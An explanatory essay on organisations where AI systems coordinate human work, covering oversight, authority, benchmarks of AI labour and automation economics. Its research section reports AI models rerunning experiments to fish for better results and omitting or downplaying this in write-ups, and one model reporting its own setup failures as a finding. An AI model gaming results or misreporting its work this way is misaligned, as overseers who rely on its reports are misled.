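# Hybrid human-AI organisations: what people still do better, how an AI can coordinate them, and how they can hold it in check

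## What is a hybrid human-AI organisation?

A hybrid human-AI organisation, or hybrid organisation for short, is one in which people and AI systems both contribute work and decisions. The AI may assist staff by drafting letters or sorting applications. It may also supervise them by deciding which jobs need doing this week, assigning those jobs to people, and following up on late ones. The study of such organisations draws on the economics of firms, psychological research into people who work with machines, and employment and company law.

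Suppose a charity cooks and delivers meals to sixty housebound people in one town. Every Sunday an AI system reads the requests, checks which volunteers are free, plans the cooking and the driving routes, orders the food and sends each of fourteen volunteers their tasks. The volunteers cook and drive. The charity's manager, its only paid employee, receives the plan on Sunday evening and can veto any part of it until Monday morning.

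It is hard to say who runs this charity without splitting the job into five functions. *Setting goals* fell to the trustees, who decided that the charity would feed housebound people and that nobody should wait more than two days for a first meal. *Coordinating* means dividing up the work, assigning it and following it up, and the AI does nearly all of this. *Doing* is the cooking and driving. *Checking* means finding out whether the plan and the meals are right. The manager does some of this on Sunday evening, and a volunteer who notices peanuts in a meal for someone with an allergy is also checking. *Answering for the result* means explaining a decision, putting it right and bearing the consequences. If a meal makes somebody ill, this falls to the manager and the trustees, whose legal duties are discussed later. The AI could write the explanation, but it has no money to pay compensation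 and no post to lose.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as email, payment and search. An AI coordinator is an AI agent that divides up work, assigns it to people and follows up on it. Contributors are the people who do that work, whether they are employees, freelancers or, as in the example, volunteers.

### Three arrangements

The five functions can lie with people or with AI in many combinations, but three arrangements cover most of what organisations try.

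In one arrangement, the AI is a tool under a person's direction. The manager asks it for a draft rota, corrects the draft and sends it out herself. Only part of the doing has moved to the AI, and the manager has some extra checking to do because she must now read a rota she did not write.

In another arrangement, the AI is a colleague that takes over whole pieces of work and passes results, or unfinished cases, to people. *AI & Humans*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, gives the example of a customer-service department. AI systems collect the facts from each customer and suggest common solutions. People take over the unusual cases, especially those with legal or financial consequences, after the AI has prepared a short brief on each. The AI does most of the work here, and also a little of the coordinating, since judging which cases are unusual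 determines which ones people handle.

When the AI is the coordinator, as at the charity, people go back to doing much of the work themselves. The AI checks whether the volunteers delivered, and somebody has to check the AI. People still set the goals and answer for the results, at least on paper. In practice, some decisions about goals pass to the AI. If sixty people have asked for meals and the kitchen can cook only fifty, an AI that ranks the requests is setting a priority that the trustees never discussed.

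This arrangement would also have a drawback even if every plan were excellent. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) draws on older research on work design for the rule that a good task is complete, meaning that it includes preparation, planning, execution and control. The volunteers have kept only the execution. Herrmann warns against dividing work so that people get only the marginal tasks left over, and a volunteer who receives a list of addresses every Monday is fairly close to that.

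### Acting for someone who cannot watch

The manager depends on a plan she did not see being made. Economists call her position the principal-agent problem. The reference entry *Agency Theory* quotes Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 definition, in which one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who performs it. (Economists use "agent" for anyone or anything that acts for another, a usage much older than AI agents.) Problems arise when the two parties' aims differ and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does.

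The textbook case is employment. An employer sees sales figures but not the effort behind them, so a bad month could be due to a lazy salesman or to wet weather. According to a popular summary from the Nobel Prize (2018), Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed independently in 1979 that the best contract ties pay to every outcome that carries information about what the employee did. Sales in the neighbouring district would be one such outcome, because the employer can use them to judge the effect of the weather.

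The charity has two of these relationships. The manager relies on an AI coordinator that she cannot watch at work, and the AI coordinator relies on volunteers whose driving it knows only from their messages. Pay helps with neither, since the volunteers are unpaid and software draws no wage. Liu (2026) argues in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that motivation, trust and employment hold human organisations together, whereas groups of AI agents depend on prompts, stored memory, tools and permissions. The manager therefore has to control the AI coordinator through its instructions and permissions. The half of the 1979 result that concerns information still applies, so she should check complaints, leftover food and mileage as well as the AI coordinator's weekly summary of its own work.

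All of this holds if the AI's objective differs from an employee's, even if the AI doesn't have interests in the way she does. For example, an AI coordinator told to minimise missed deliveries may plan routes so long that volunteers quit.

### Formal and real authority

The manager can veto the plan, but she may not control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard account of this difference, defines formal authority as the recognised right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to lie with whoever has the information.

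A factory manager must approve the purchase of a new machine. Her maintenance engineer has spent three weeks with the suppliers and recommends one of several models, and she has twenty minutes to decide. She knows he may favour a machine he already knows how to repair, but if she overrules him without knowing the machines herself, she will probably choose something worse, so she signs. Nobody has broken a rule, but the engineer has real authority over the purchase while the manager's authority is only formal.

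Aghion and Tirole's model makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability that the manager learns what each option is worth, and *q* the probability that the engineer does. Her best option yields a profit *B*. His favourite yields her, on average, only a fraction *α* of that, where *α* measures how far their aims agree. If she is informed, she picks her own best option. If she is not and he is, she accepts his. If neither knows anything, they buy nothing, because a blind choice could be disastrous. Her expected payoff is therefore

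*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB* − (the cost to her of investigating),

and he has real authority with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. With illustrative values of *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.7, the manager decides in 20% of cases, the engineer in 72%, and in 8% nothing happens. She gets about 70% of the best possible profit, before the cost of investigating. Now give her so many other duties that *p* falls to 0.05. The engineer decides in about 86% of cases and her share drops to about 65%. Her rights have not changed at all.

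In this model, it is rational for a manager to approve plans without reading them closely, as long as the subordinate is better informed and their aims are not too far apart. A manager who approves 98% of an AI coordinator's plans may be negligent or may have a good coordinator, and the approval rate doesn't show which. That depends on *α*, which she can estimate only by investigating at least some of the plans properly.

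Several of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole list as shifting real authority downwards fit the charity quite closely. One is overload. Another is urgency, because a superior with little time cannot investigate. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A manager who first sees the plan on Sunday evening, with the food already on order, is in a similar position. Herrmann observes that, in organisations generally, management's rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice. A right of veto that nobody has used for a year may not have become part of that practice.

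One part of Aghion and Tirole's theory fits AI badly. They argue that a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, so a superior who supervises less, or hands over the formal right to decide, gets more initiative in return. They even conclude that a well-run firm keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, because this makes a promise not to interfere credible. But an AI coordinator presumably plans as thoroughly the week after a veto as the week before. If so, supervising it less still reduces control but brings little extra initiative, which leaves the manager's scarce time as the chief reason to delegate. The initiative argument still applies to the people the AI coordinates, since volunteers whose suggestions it keeps overriding may well stop making them.

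### Three forms of oversight

A person can oversee an AI coordinator before it acts, while it acts, or afterwards, and the timing affects how much real authority the person keeps.

With approval beforehand, nothing happens until a person agrees. Because every decision needs their attention, even trivial ones, this is the form of control in which overload most easily leads people to approve decisions without examining them, although it looks like the tightest.

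Monitoring with a power to intervene lets the AI coordinator go ahead while a person watches and can stop it. Aghion and Tirole call the equivalent arrangement between people contingent delegation. In their analysis, the superior steps in only when leaving a decision alone would lose more than reversing it once it is under way, so the power to intervene is more valuable when reversal causes less loss. If recalling the drivers after they have set off wastes £100 of food, a sensible manager will let any mistake that loses less than £100 stand, even if she spots it in time.

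Auditing afterwards means examining the records once the decisions have taken effect. It cannot undo Tuesday's deliveries, but it can change what the AI coordinator may do next month and establish what happened if somebody is owed an apology or compensation. It takes little work, because an auditor can check a sample, but it comes too late to prevent harm that cannot be reversed. The charity would probably want approval for large payments and anything that involves allergies, monitoring for the routes, and auditing for the tone of the messages.

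How much oversight an AI needs depends on how reliable it is. Herrmann describes two strategies. One is to restrict AI to uses where it has proved reliable. The other is to accept less reliable systems for the sake of efficiency and put them under strict human oversight. He sees merit in the second because it keeps people's knowledge in use. It works only if the overseers stay alert, and psychologists had doubts about this long before AI coordinators existed.

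### From the Fitts list to AI agents

In 1951 ten researchers under the psychologist Paul Fitts advised American aviation authorities on how to divide air-traffic control between people and machines. Engineers later named their eleven-entry comparison the Fitts list. The group judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at fast and forceful movement, routine repetition, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculation and deduction, and doing many things at once. They added that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and machines have since overtaken people on several of the human entries.

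Their advice on monitoring has held up better than the list. They considered a fully automatic system with a person standing by to take over, and thought standing by was one of the worst jobs to give someone who had to stay awake. A person monitoring with nothing to do gets bored, and in an emergency has to act without a clear understanding of what happened in the preceding minutes. They recommended that machines monitor people instead.

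The Fitts list compares people and machines one task at a time. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was more interested in what the two could do together. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed a close partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He had some evidence of how much routine work there was, though only from a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs.

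Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually do most of the thinking. He thought the period before then might last ten, fifteen or five hundred years. He distinguished this partnership from some large computer-centred systems of the 1950s, in which the remaining people were there mainly to perform functions that engineers had failed to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines". If an AI coordinator sends a charity volunteer out to drive because the charity has no robot to do it, the arrangement is closer to a humanly extended machine than to symbiosis.

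Software began to direct people on a large scale with gig platforms, which offer taxi rides or deliveries through an app. The app offers a driver the next job, tracks it and collects the customer's rating, and a driver whose rating falls too low can lose access to the work. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or discipline workers. Liu cites a 2020 review by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin for the finding that such systems increasingly allocate, evaluate and discipline work in organisations. But that generation of software relied on designers to reduce each job to a few details, such as a pick-up point, a destination and a price. It could not have run the charity, where a volunteer writes that her car is in the garage until Thursday but she could peel vegetables.

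AI agents built on language models can handle that message. They can break a loosely stated goal into steps, write instructions for each step in ordinary language, read the reply and negotiate a change. Schneier and Sanders stress that they also act, by querying databases, sending emails and making payments. Their main example is Claude Research, a feature from the AI company Anthropic, in which a lead AI agent splits a research question into parts, hands these to cheaper AI agents and orders another round if the results are not good enough. Anthropic's advice on how the lead should delegate resembles advice for human managers: state the objective, specify the output, say which tools to use and set the limits. The example shows an AI writing instructions that a person could also follow, and an AI could email such instructions to a volunteer. It does not show that an AI can manage people,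 because all the workers in it are AI agents, and the trials that tested this directly had mixed results.

Liu cautions against reading too much into the resemblance between groups of AI agents and human organisations. AI agents may be called planners, reviewers or managers, but AI reviewers that share the same errors can agree without having judged independently. Each handoff between agents also risks losing context that the next one needs. In Liu's computer experiments, which included 8,000 simulated tasks under seven forms of organisation, the forms that copied human teams often did worse when they added such handoffs. Most of those tasks were synthetic, so the result is better evidence that handoffs can harm performance than of how much they would harm it in a real office. Liu proposes designing the point at which AI work enters human work by specifying which outputs may cross, what evidence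 must accompany them, and where a person's judgement remains compulsory.

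## Which work do people still do better than AI?

The answer to this question depends on the date. Machines took decades to overtake people on parts of the Fitts list, whereas the best AI score on one test of paid freelance work rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. People are still far ahead on that test. They also seem to be ahead at choosing research questions, at work that depends on unwritten knowledge, and at much manual work. AI systems have recently beaten strong human competitors in persuasion and forecasting, which many people would once have listed as human strengths.

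### Complete paid projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the freelance test, the *Remote Labor Index*, mainly from real commissions. They recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. From 550 samples they arrived at 240 projects, each consisting of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, although the median was 11.5 hours and $200. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and in another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute animated advertisement.

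An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they used an overall judgement instead. Three evaluators decide each case by majority, and Scale Labs' current ranking page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

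The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's news report *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, because evaluators had scored only 218 projects at that point.) Chance could move such a score by four or five points either way, but the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is probably too large to be due to chance. The ranking does not include Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026, so the best current figure may well be higher.

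Some of the rise came from giving the AI agents more resources and adding a review step. In 2025 each agent had a budget of $30 per project. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional programs and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. A second AI agent also reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. An organisation that gives an AI the brief and accepts the first result should expect less than 15.8%.

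In the July results, the AI agents were no less successful at tasks that had taken professionals longer. They could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which are quick jobs for a skilled person, yet they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A manager therefore can't rely on giving the AI the short jobs and her staff the long ones.

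AI looks much better on GDPval, a test from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their usual work. One task is to draw up a quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to turn two investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the AI's document with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026. Experts preferred its work on 60% of tasks and called a tie on another 14%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's launch page for a much newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts that model at the forefront of professional work,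 but this is a developer's description of its own product.

JobBench is based on work that people want to hand over to AI. It draws on WORKBank, a survey that asked more than 1,500 workers whether they would want an AI agent to take over each task in their own occupation. WORKBank comes from the Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a project that has also compared, step by step, how people and AI agents do the same jobs. According to the JobBench project blog (2026), the benchmark covers occupations in which workers were keen to delegate and the economic stakes were high, and its tasks are built around messy and contradictory files. The paper, *JobBench* (2026), describes 130 tasks in 35 occupations, with 4,631 yes-or-no criteria, or about 36 per task. The criteria form chains, and an AI earns credit for a chain only if every step in it holds. An AI with an independent 90%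 chance of getting each of five linked steps right would complete the whole chain only 59% of the time.

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, scored highest of 36 models on JobBench, with 45.9 out of 100. No model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 20. Two months later, Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 had taken the lead, according to *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, a notice from the ACTION Institute, which helped fund the test.

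The tests can therefore give very different results for the same generation of models. In February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham say one reason is the kind of output. GDPval tasks mostly end in text or an office document, while the Remote Labor Index has more video, 3D models and other work that evaluators can judge by eye or ear, and AI is generally weaker at such work. Its projects also take people about four times as long on average.

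The scoring rules also matter. Suppose an AI writes a good forty-page market report in which one chart contradicts the text. An expert grader for GDPval may still prefer it if the professional's report is thin. Under JobBench's rules, it would lose credit for every chain that runs through the chart and keep the rest. On the Remote Labor Index, it fails if a reasonable client would send it back, with no partial credit for the other thirty-nine pages. The Remote Labor Index's rule is the closest to what a business needs if it wants to know whether it can stop employing somebody. GDPval is probably more informative for a business that wants to know whether its staff would save time by starting from the AI's draft.

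All three tests leave out much of what a job involves. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the AI everything it needs in one instruction, with no client to question and no company policy to follow. They expect that even an AI with perfect scores would not replace professionals, who would instead plan, delegate and check the work.

Epoch AI has since tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, to get closer to the conditions of real employment. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that a human employee would have to meet. They warn that this doesn't mean the work is two-thirds of the way to being automated, because the AI may be meeting the easier criteria, and a manager would have rejected or revised every piece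 of this work if an employee had submitted it. Epoch has partly automated only one task in its daily work, chart-making, which it removed from the test because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time.

### Judging what is worth doing and whether a result holds

Licklider left people to choose the criteria and judge the results. Research is a good test of whether he is still right, because researchers have to decide what to try next and when to believe a result.

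Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central question of a good unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the results. The agents could not have seen the answer, and the graders knew the problem as well as anyone. In July 2026 the team reported on two such papers, both submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

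Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But a later experiment with a numerical target supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5's method achieved none of the human technique's gains. Sol's achieved 35% of them on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training and excluded gains that did not count.

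The models' behaviour when they got stuck is perhaps more worrying than their scores. Both reran almost identical experiments, which makes a useless method look good. If such a method's results vary at random, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true value. In its working notes, Fable 5 described some of the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was cheating or confusion. Either way, someone who relied on the write-ups would have wrongly believed that the models had made two discoveries.

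Hong and colleagues saw a more innocent example of the same weakness at Epoch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person might make the same mistake, but an experienced researcher would probably wonder why so many answers were missing.

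AI clearly did better than people, however, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen and colleagues, 2026). In this study, AI systems proposed training methods and data to reduce ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without damaging the models' general ability. Their best methods worked, including on a test they had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods proposed by 28 experienced human researchers did worse, and starting from the humans' ideas did not help the automated researchers.

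The comparison was uneven. The human researchers had at most eight hours and one attempt at submitting a method, whereas in ordinary research they would try something, look at the result and try again. The paper also compares their methods with the best of the automated ones. So the study doesn't show that AI would beat the same 28 people over six months. It is still strong evidence that, for this kind of problem, an organisation can get good methods from AI without an expert's guidance.

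The two findings may differ because of how much people had decided beforehand. Each of the ten faults already had a public benchmark, so somebody had decided that a fault such as deception was worth reducing and worked out how to measure it. The AI agents in the shadow evaluations had to work out for themselves what evidence would answer the question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe contains many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, and that automated work on them can contain systematic errors that both people and AI miss. The paper offers no experimental evidence for this, but its argument is a reason not to extend Chen and colleagues' result to problems without a good measure.

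A larger study suggests that AI falls short of people more in originality than in care. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 AI agents that spent twelve weeks in laboratories set up by people, who chose the broad themes and let the agents decide the rest. Each agent typically carried one study through to publication. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' papers were rated higher on rigour, clarity and detail, but lower on novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, against 20% of the agents'. However, language models did the rating, from the text of the papers. The same study found that reviews of text alone missed errors in the agents' code, so the agents' papers may have scored higher on rigour partly because they sounded rigorous.

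Language models are also poor at deciding whether finished work is good enough to accept. The Remote Labor Index built an AI judge to replace its expensive human evaluators, and tuned it until it matched them on older models. On newer models, the judge was too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. One project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To discover this, an evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it from several sides, which AI agents still do badly. The judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so a manager could use it to choose between two AI systems, but not to decide whether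 a particular project is good enough to send to the client.

Here people have kept their lead at a price, since every acceptance takes skilled human time.

### Knowledge that is local or unwritten

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times reported the group's account under the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

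The dispute is about credit, and the two accounts are partly compatible, because "helped to discover" allows for other contributors. But if the group is right, part of what looked like the AI's insight came from one laboratory's years of work. The case also shows how people can lose this kind of advantage. Four years of results are a human advantage while they stay in the laboratory's notebooks and its members' heads. Once somebody types them into a conversation, the AI can use them as well as the laboratory can, and perhaps faster.

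The published tests measure very little of such knowledge, because their designers took care to remove the need for it. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who did the job also supplied the brief and the files, so that they would contain everything needed to complete it. This makes the test fair, but in real work, finding out what the client forgot to mention is often the hard part. A freelancer who has worked for the tree-care company before may already know that its owner hates cartoon squirrels.

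Epoch's experiment comes closer. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. It produced a cluttered chart with too much information, whereas a staff designer made a simple one. The AI had to infer the rule behind the examples, and Hong and colleagues found that AI is generally weak at this. One organisation's house style is thin evidence for a general claim, but it suggests that giving an AI the files is not always enough to give it what the staff know.

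At the charity from the previous section, a volunteer may know that Mr Khan takes three minutes to reach the door, or that a particular street floods after rain. The AI coordinator can plan better than she can from the information it has on record, but it will still send the driver down the flooded street until somebody tells it about the flooding.

### Physical presence and personal relationships

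Robots can do many physical tasks, but people usually do them at lower cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can now perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the American economy, which take up 34% of all working hours, though mostly only in limited settings. Robots are so expensive that they can compete with human labour on cost for just 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take forty years to reach 10%.

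Most people in physical jobs are safe from robots for now because they are cheaper than robots, and only some because they do the work better. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to robots, but present robots can do little of the work of nurses and general repairers, even in highly controlled surroundings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, robots still generally struggle in unstructured environments, except for autonomous vehicles, which have reached mass deployment with promising early safety records.

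Anthropic also estimates that over the past fifty years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they could not do before. At that rate, they would take about 34 years to become able to do half of what is left. Rapid progress in AI could shorten this, and a company that sells AI has no obvious reason to understate progress. But the estimate suggests that anyone who assigns work by today's abilities can rely on people for physical work longer than for spreadsheet work.

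At the charity, this splits each delivery into two parts. A self-driving car could perhaps take the meals across town, but for some time the charity will still need a person to carry each meal up a narrow staircase, clear a space on the kitchen table and notice if yesterday's meal is still there.

Anthropic finds that the tasks neither robots nor language models can yet do are either highly interpersonal or need physical skills beyond present robots, but few people have tested AI on the interpersonal ones. The Decoder reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford compared 43 tests of AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in all, against the American labour market. The tests concentrated on programming and almost entirely left out interpersonal interaction. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and customer service because an evaluator can't judge them from a folder of files.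 This lack of tests doesn't show that people are better at all interpersonal work, and AI already does better than people at one part of it.

### Where the human lead has gone

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

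The donations make this hard to dismiss, because giving money is a better sign of persuasion than ticking a box on a questionnaire. But donations don't measure the rest of the relationship, such as whether the donor still trusts the charity a year later. Fundraisers have to maintain that relationship as well as persuade people to give, so this result covers only part of their job. Still, a charity would now be wrong to keep its fundraising calls for human staff purely because it thinks people are more convincing.

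The other case is forecasting, where an AI won a Metaculus Cup in 2026. The Cup is a seasonal tournament run by Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. A single win is weaker evidence than it looks, because the winner of a forecasting tournament is usually both good and lucky, and the AI could easily finish lower in the next one. But luck alone rarely takes a poor forecaster to first place, so the result is enough to undermine the idea that judgement under uncertainty is a human speciality. It is also surprising given the failures in research, because forecasters too must weigh incomplete evidence and decide how far to believe it.

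### What the surviving advantages have in common

People tend to keep their lead when nobody can score the result cheaply and quickly, or when the AI cannot get at something the job requires, such as a fact in somebody's head or a physical staircase. This explains most of these cases. Forecasts are easier to score than research because the event either happens or doesn't, and donations can be counted. The ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study came with benchmarks, while the papers in the shadow evaluations needed their own authors to grade them. The Remote Labor Index had to give up checklists because no list of criteria captured what a client would accept.

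The explanation is more useful than a list of human qualities. A list that included "social skills" and "judgement" would have led someone to expect, wrongly, that people are better than AI at persuasion and forecasting.

It has exceptions, though. A clear measure of success doesn't guarantee that AI is already ahead. Transcribing music is fairly easy to check against the recording, which contains everything the transcriber needs, yet the AI agents in the July 2026 results could not do it. Owen and Bye's models had a numerical target and plenty of computing, but got at most a small part of the way to the target. A messy physical setting doesn't guarantee that people are ahead either, since autonomous vehicles work on public roads.

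How easily a task can be scored may be a better guide to where the human lead will shrink next, because developers can train a model against a score and see at once whether it has improved. If so, AI should catch up fairly soon at music transcription, while people should stay ahead for longer at deciding which research question to spend the next two years on. This is a guess from a handful of cases, most of them less than a year old.

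Rather than rely on the guess, a hybrid organisation can do as Epoch did and keep a set of its own routine tasks, with a clear standard for acceptable work. It can run each new model on them and consider handing a task over once the first attempt is good enough most of the time. The charity might use twenty old Sunday plans, including the one for the week the street flooded.

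## Why might people keep work that AI does better?

Suppose the charity tries a new model on its twenty old Sunday plans and finds that the model plans better than the manager. She might still be right to keep some of the planning. Economists give four main reasons for leaving such work with people. Computing power may be more valuable when used for other work, a person who gives up some tasks may do the rest much better, checking the AI's work may cost too much, and people may want a person to do the work or make the decision. All four reasons depend on conditions that may not last.

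### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI can write 10 reports or do 4 inspections with an hour of computing, while a person can write 1 report or do 2 inspections in an hour. The AI is better at both. But each inspection uses computing time in which the AI could have written two and a half reports, whereas a person who does an inspection gives up only half a report. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in inspections, meaning that she gives up less other work to do them.

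Suppose an organisation has ten hours of the AI's time and ten of the person's, and needs 20 inspections and as many reports as possible. If the AI inspects, it takes five hours and writes 50 reports in the other five, while the person writes 10. If the person inspects, it takes her all ten hours, and the AI writes 100 reports. The organisation therefore gets 40 more reports when the person inspects, even though the AI inspects twice as fast.

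This works because the organisation has only ten hours of computing. If it could buy unlimited computing at $2 an hour, an inspection by the AI would cost $0.50, and nobody would pay more than $1 for an hour of human work that yields two inspections. She would earn only $0.20 an hour writing reports, so inspecting would still be her best job. On these figures, her hour is worth at most half the price of an hour of computing, so computing would have to cost at least $30 an hour for her to earn $15. Comparative advantage shows who should do what, but it doesn't guarantee anybody a living wage. If she can earn more elsewhere, she will leave, and the AI will do the inspections too.

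So the argument depends on whether there will always be more useful work than computing to do it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) finds the same dependence in a model of a whole economy. In the model, a person who knows exactly as much as the AI earns the rental price of the computing that could replace her. In an extension where computing exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

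The example also assumes that handing work over takes no time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a series of steps, each done by a person alone, by a person with AI's help, or by AI as part of an unbroken run called a chain. They show that AI can then end up with a step in which a person has the comparative advantage. Suppose that answering a complaint means summarising the file, judging whether the complaint is fair and writing a reply, and that a person has the comparative advantage in judging. She needs three minutes to check anything the AI hands over and four to judge. If the AI does only the first and last steps, she checks twice and judges once, which takes ten minutes. If the AI does all three, she checks once and perhaps spends another four minutes, on average, repairing its worse judgements. That takes seven minutes,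 so the judging goes to the AI as well.

A later version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* adds that the gains come only when AI is good enough to make longer chains worthwhile. As models improve, an office may therefore change little for some time, and then AI may take over several neighbouring steps at once.

### Bottlenecks

In 1986 a faulty rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, though the rest of the shuttle was sound. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory of production after the seal. In it, a product needs several tasks and one task done badly spoils the whole, so the product's value depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, she has more time for the others and does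 them better. They call this the focus mechanism.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas models a worker who has *T* hours for *n* tasks, where the quality of each task is *a* times the hours she gives it. Working alone, she produces (*aT*/*n*)ⁿ. If AI does *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, the output becomes θᵏ × (*aT*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Take four tasks and an eight-hour day, and let 1 be the quality that she reaches in two hours.

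| Tasks done by AI | Her hours on each remaining task | Output if AI's quality is 0.8 | Output if AI's quality is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.0 | 13.5 |
| 4 | none | 0.4 | 5.1 |

An AI of quality 0.8 does every task worse than the worker did when she handled all four, yet output more than doubles when it takes over two of them. An AI of quality 1.5 does all four better than she did, but output is still higher if she keeps one, because she reaches quality 4 when she spends all eight hours on it. So a person may keep a task that AI does better than she used to, as long as she can do it at least as well as AI once it is her only task.

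The right-hand column also shows why firms may automate several tasks at once. If automating each task costs the equivalent of 3 units of output, automating one loses money, because output rises by only 2.6. Automating three costs 9 units but raises output by 12.5. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that judging tasks one by one is a mistake. They also conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual measures of a job's "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate job losses.

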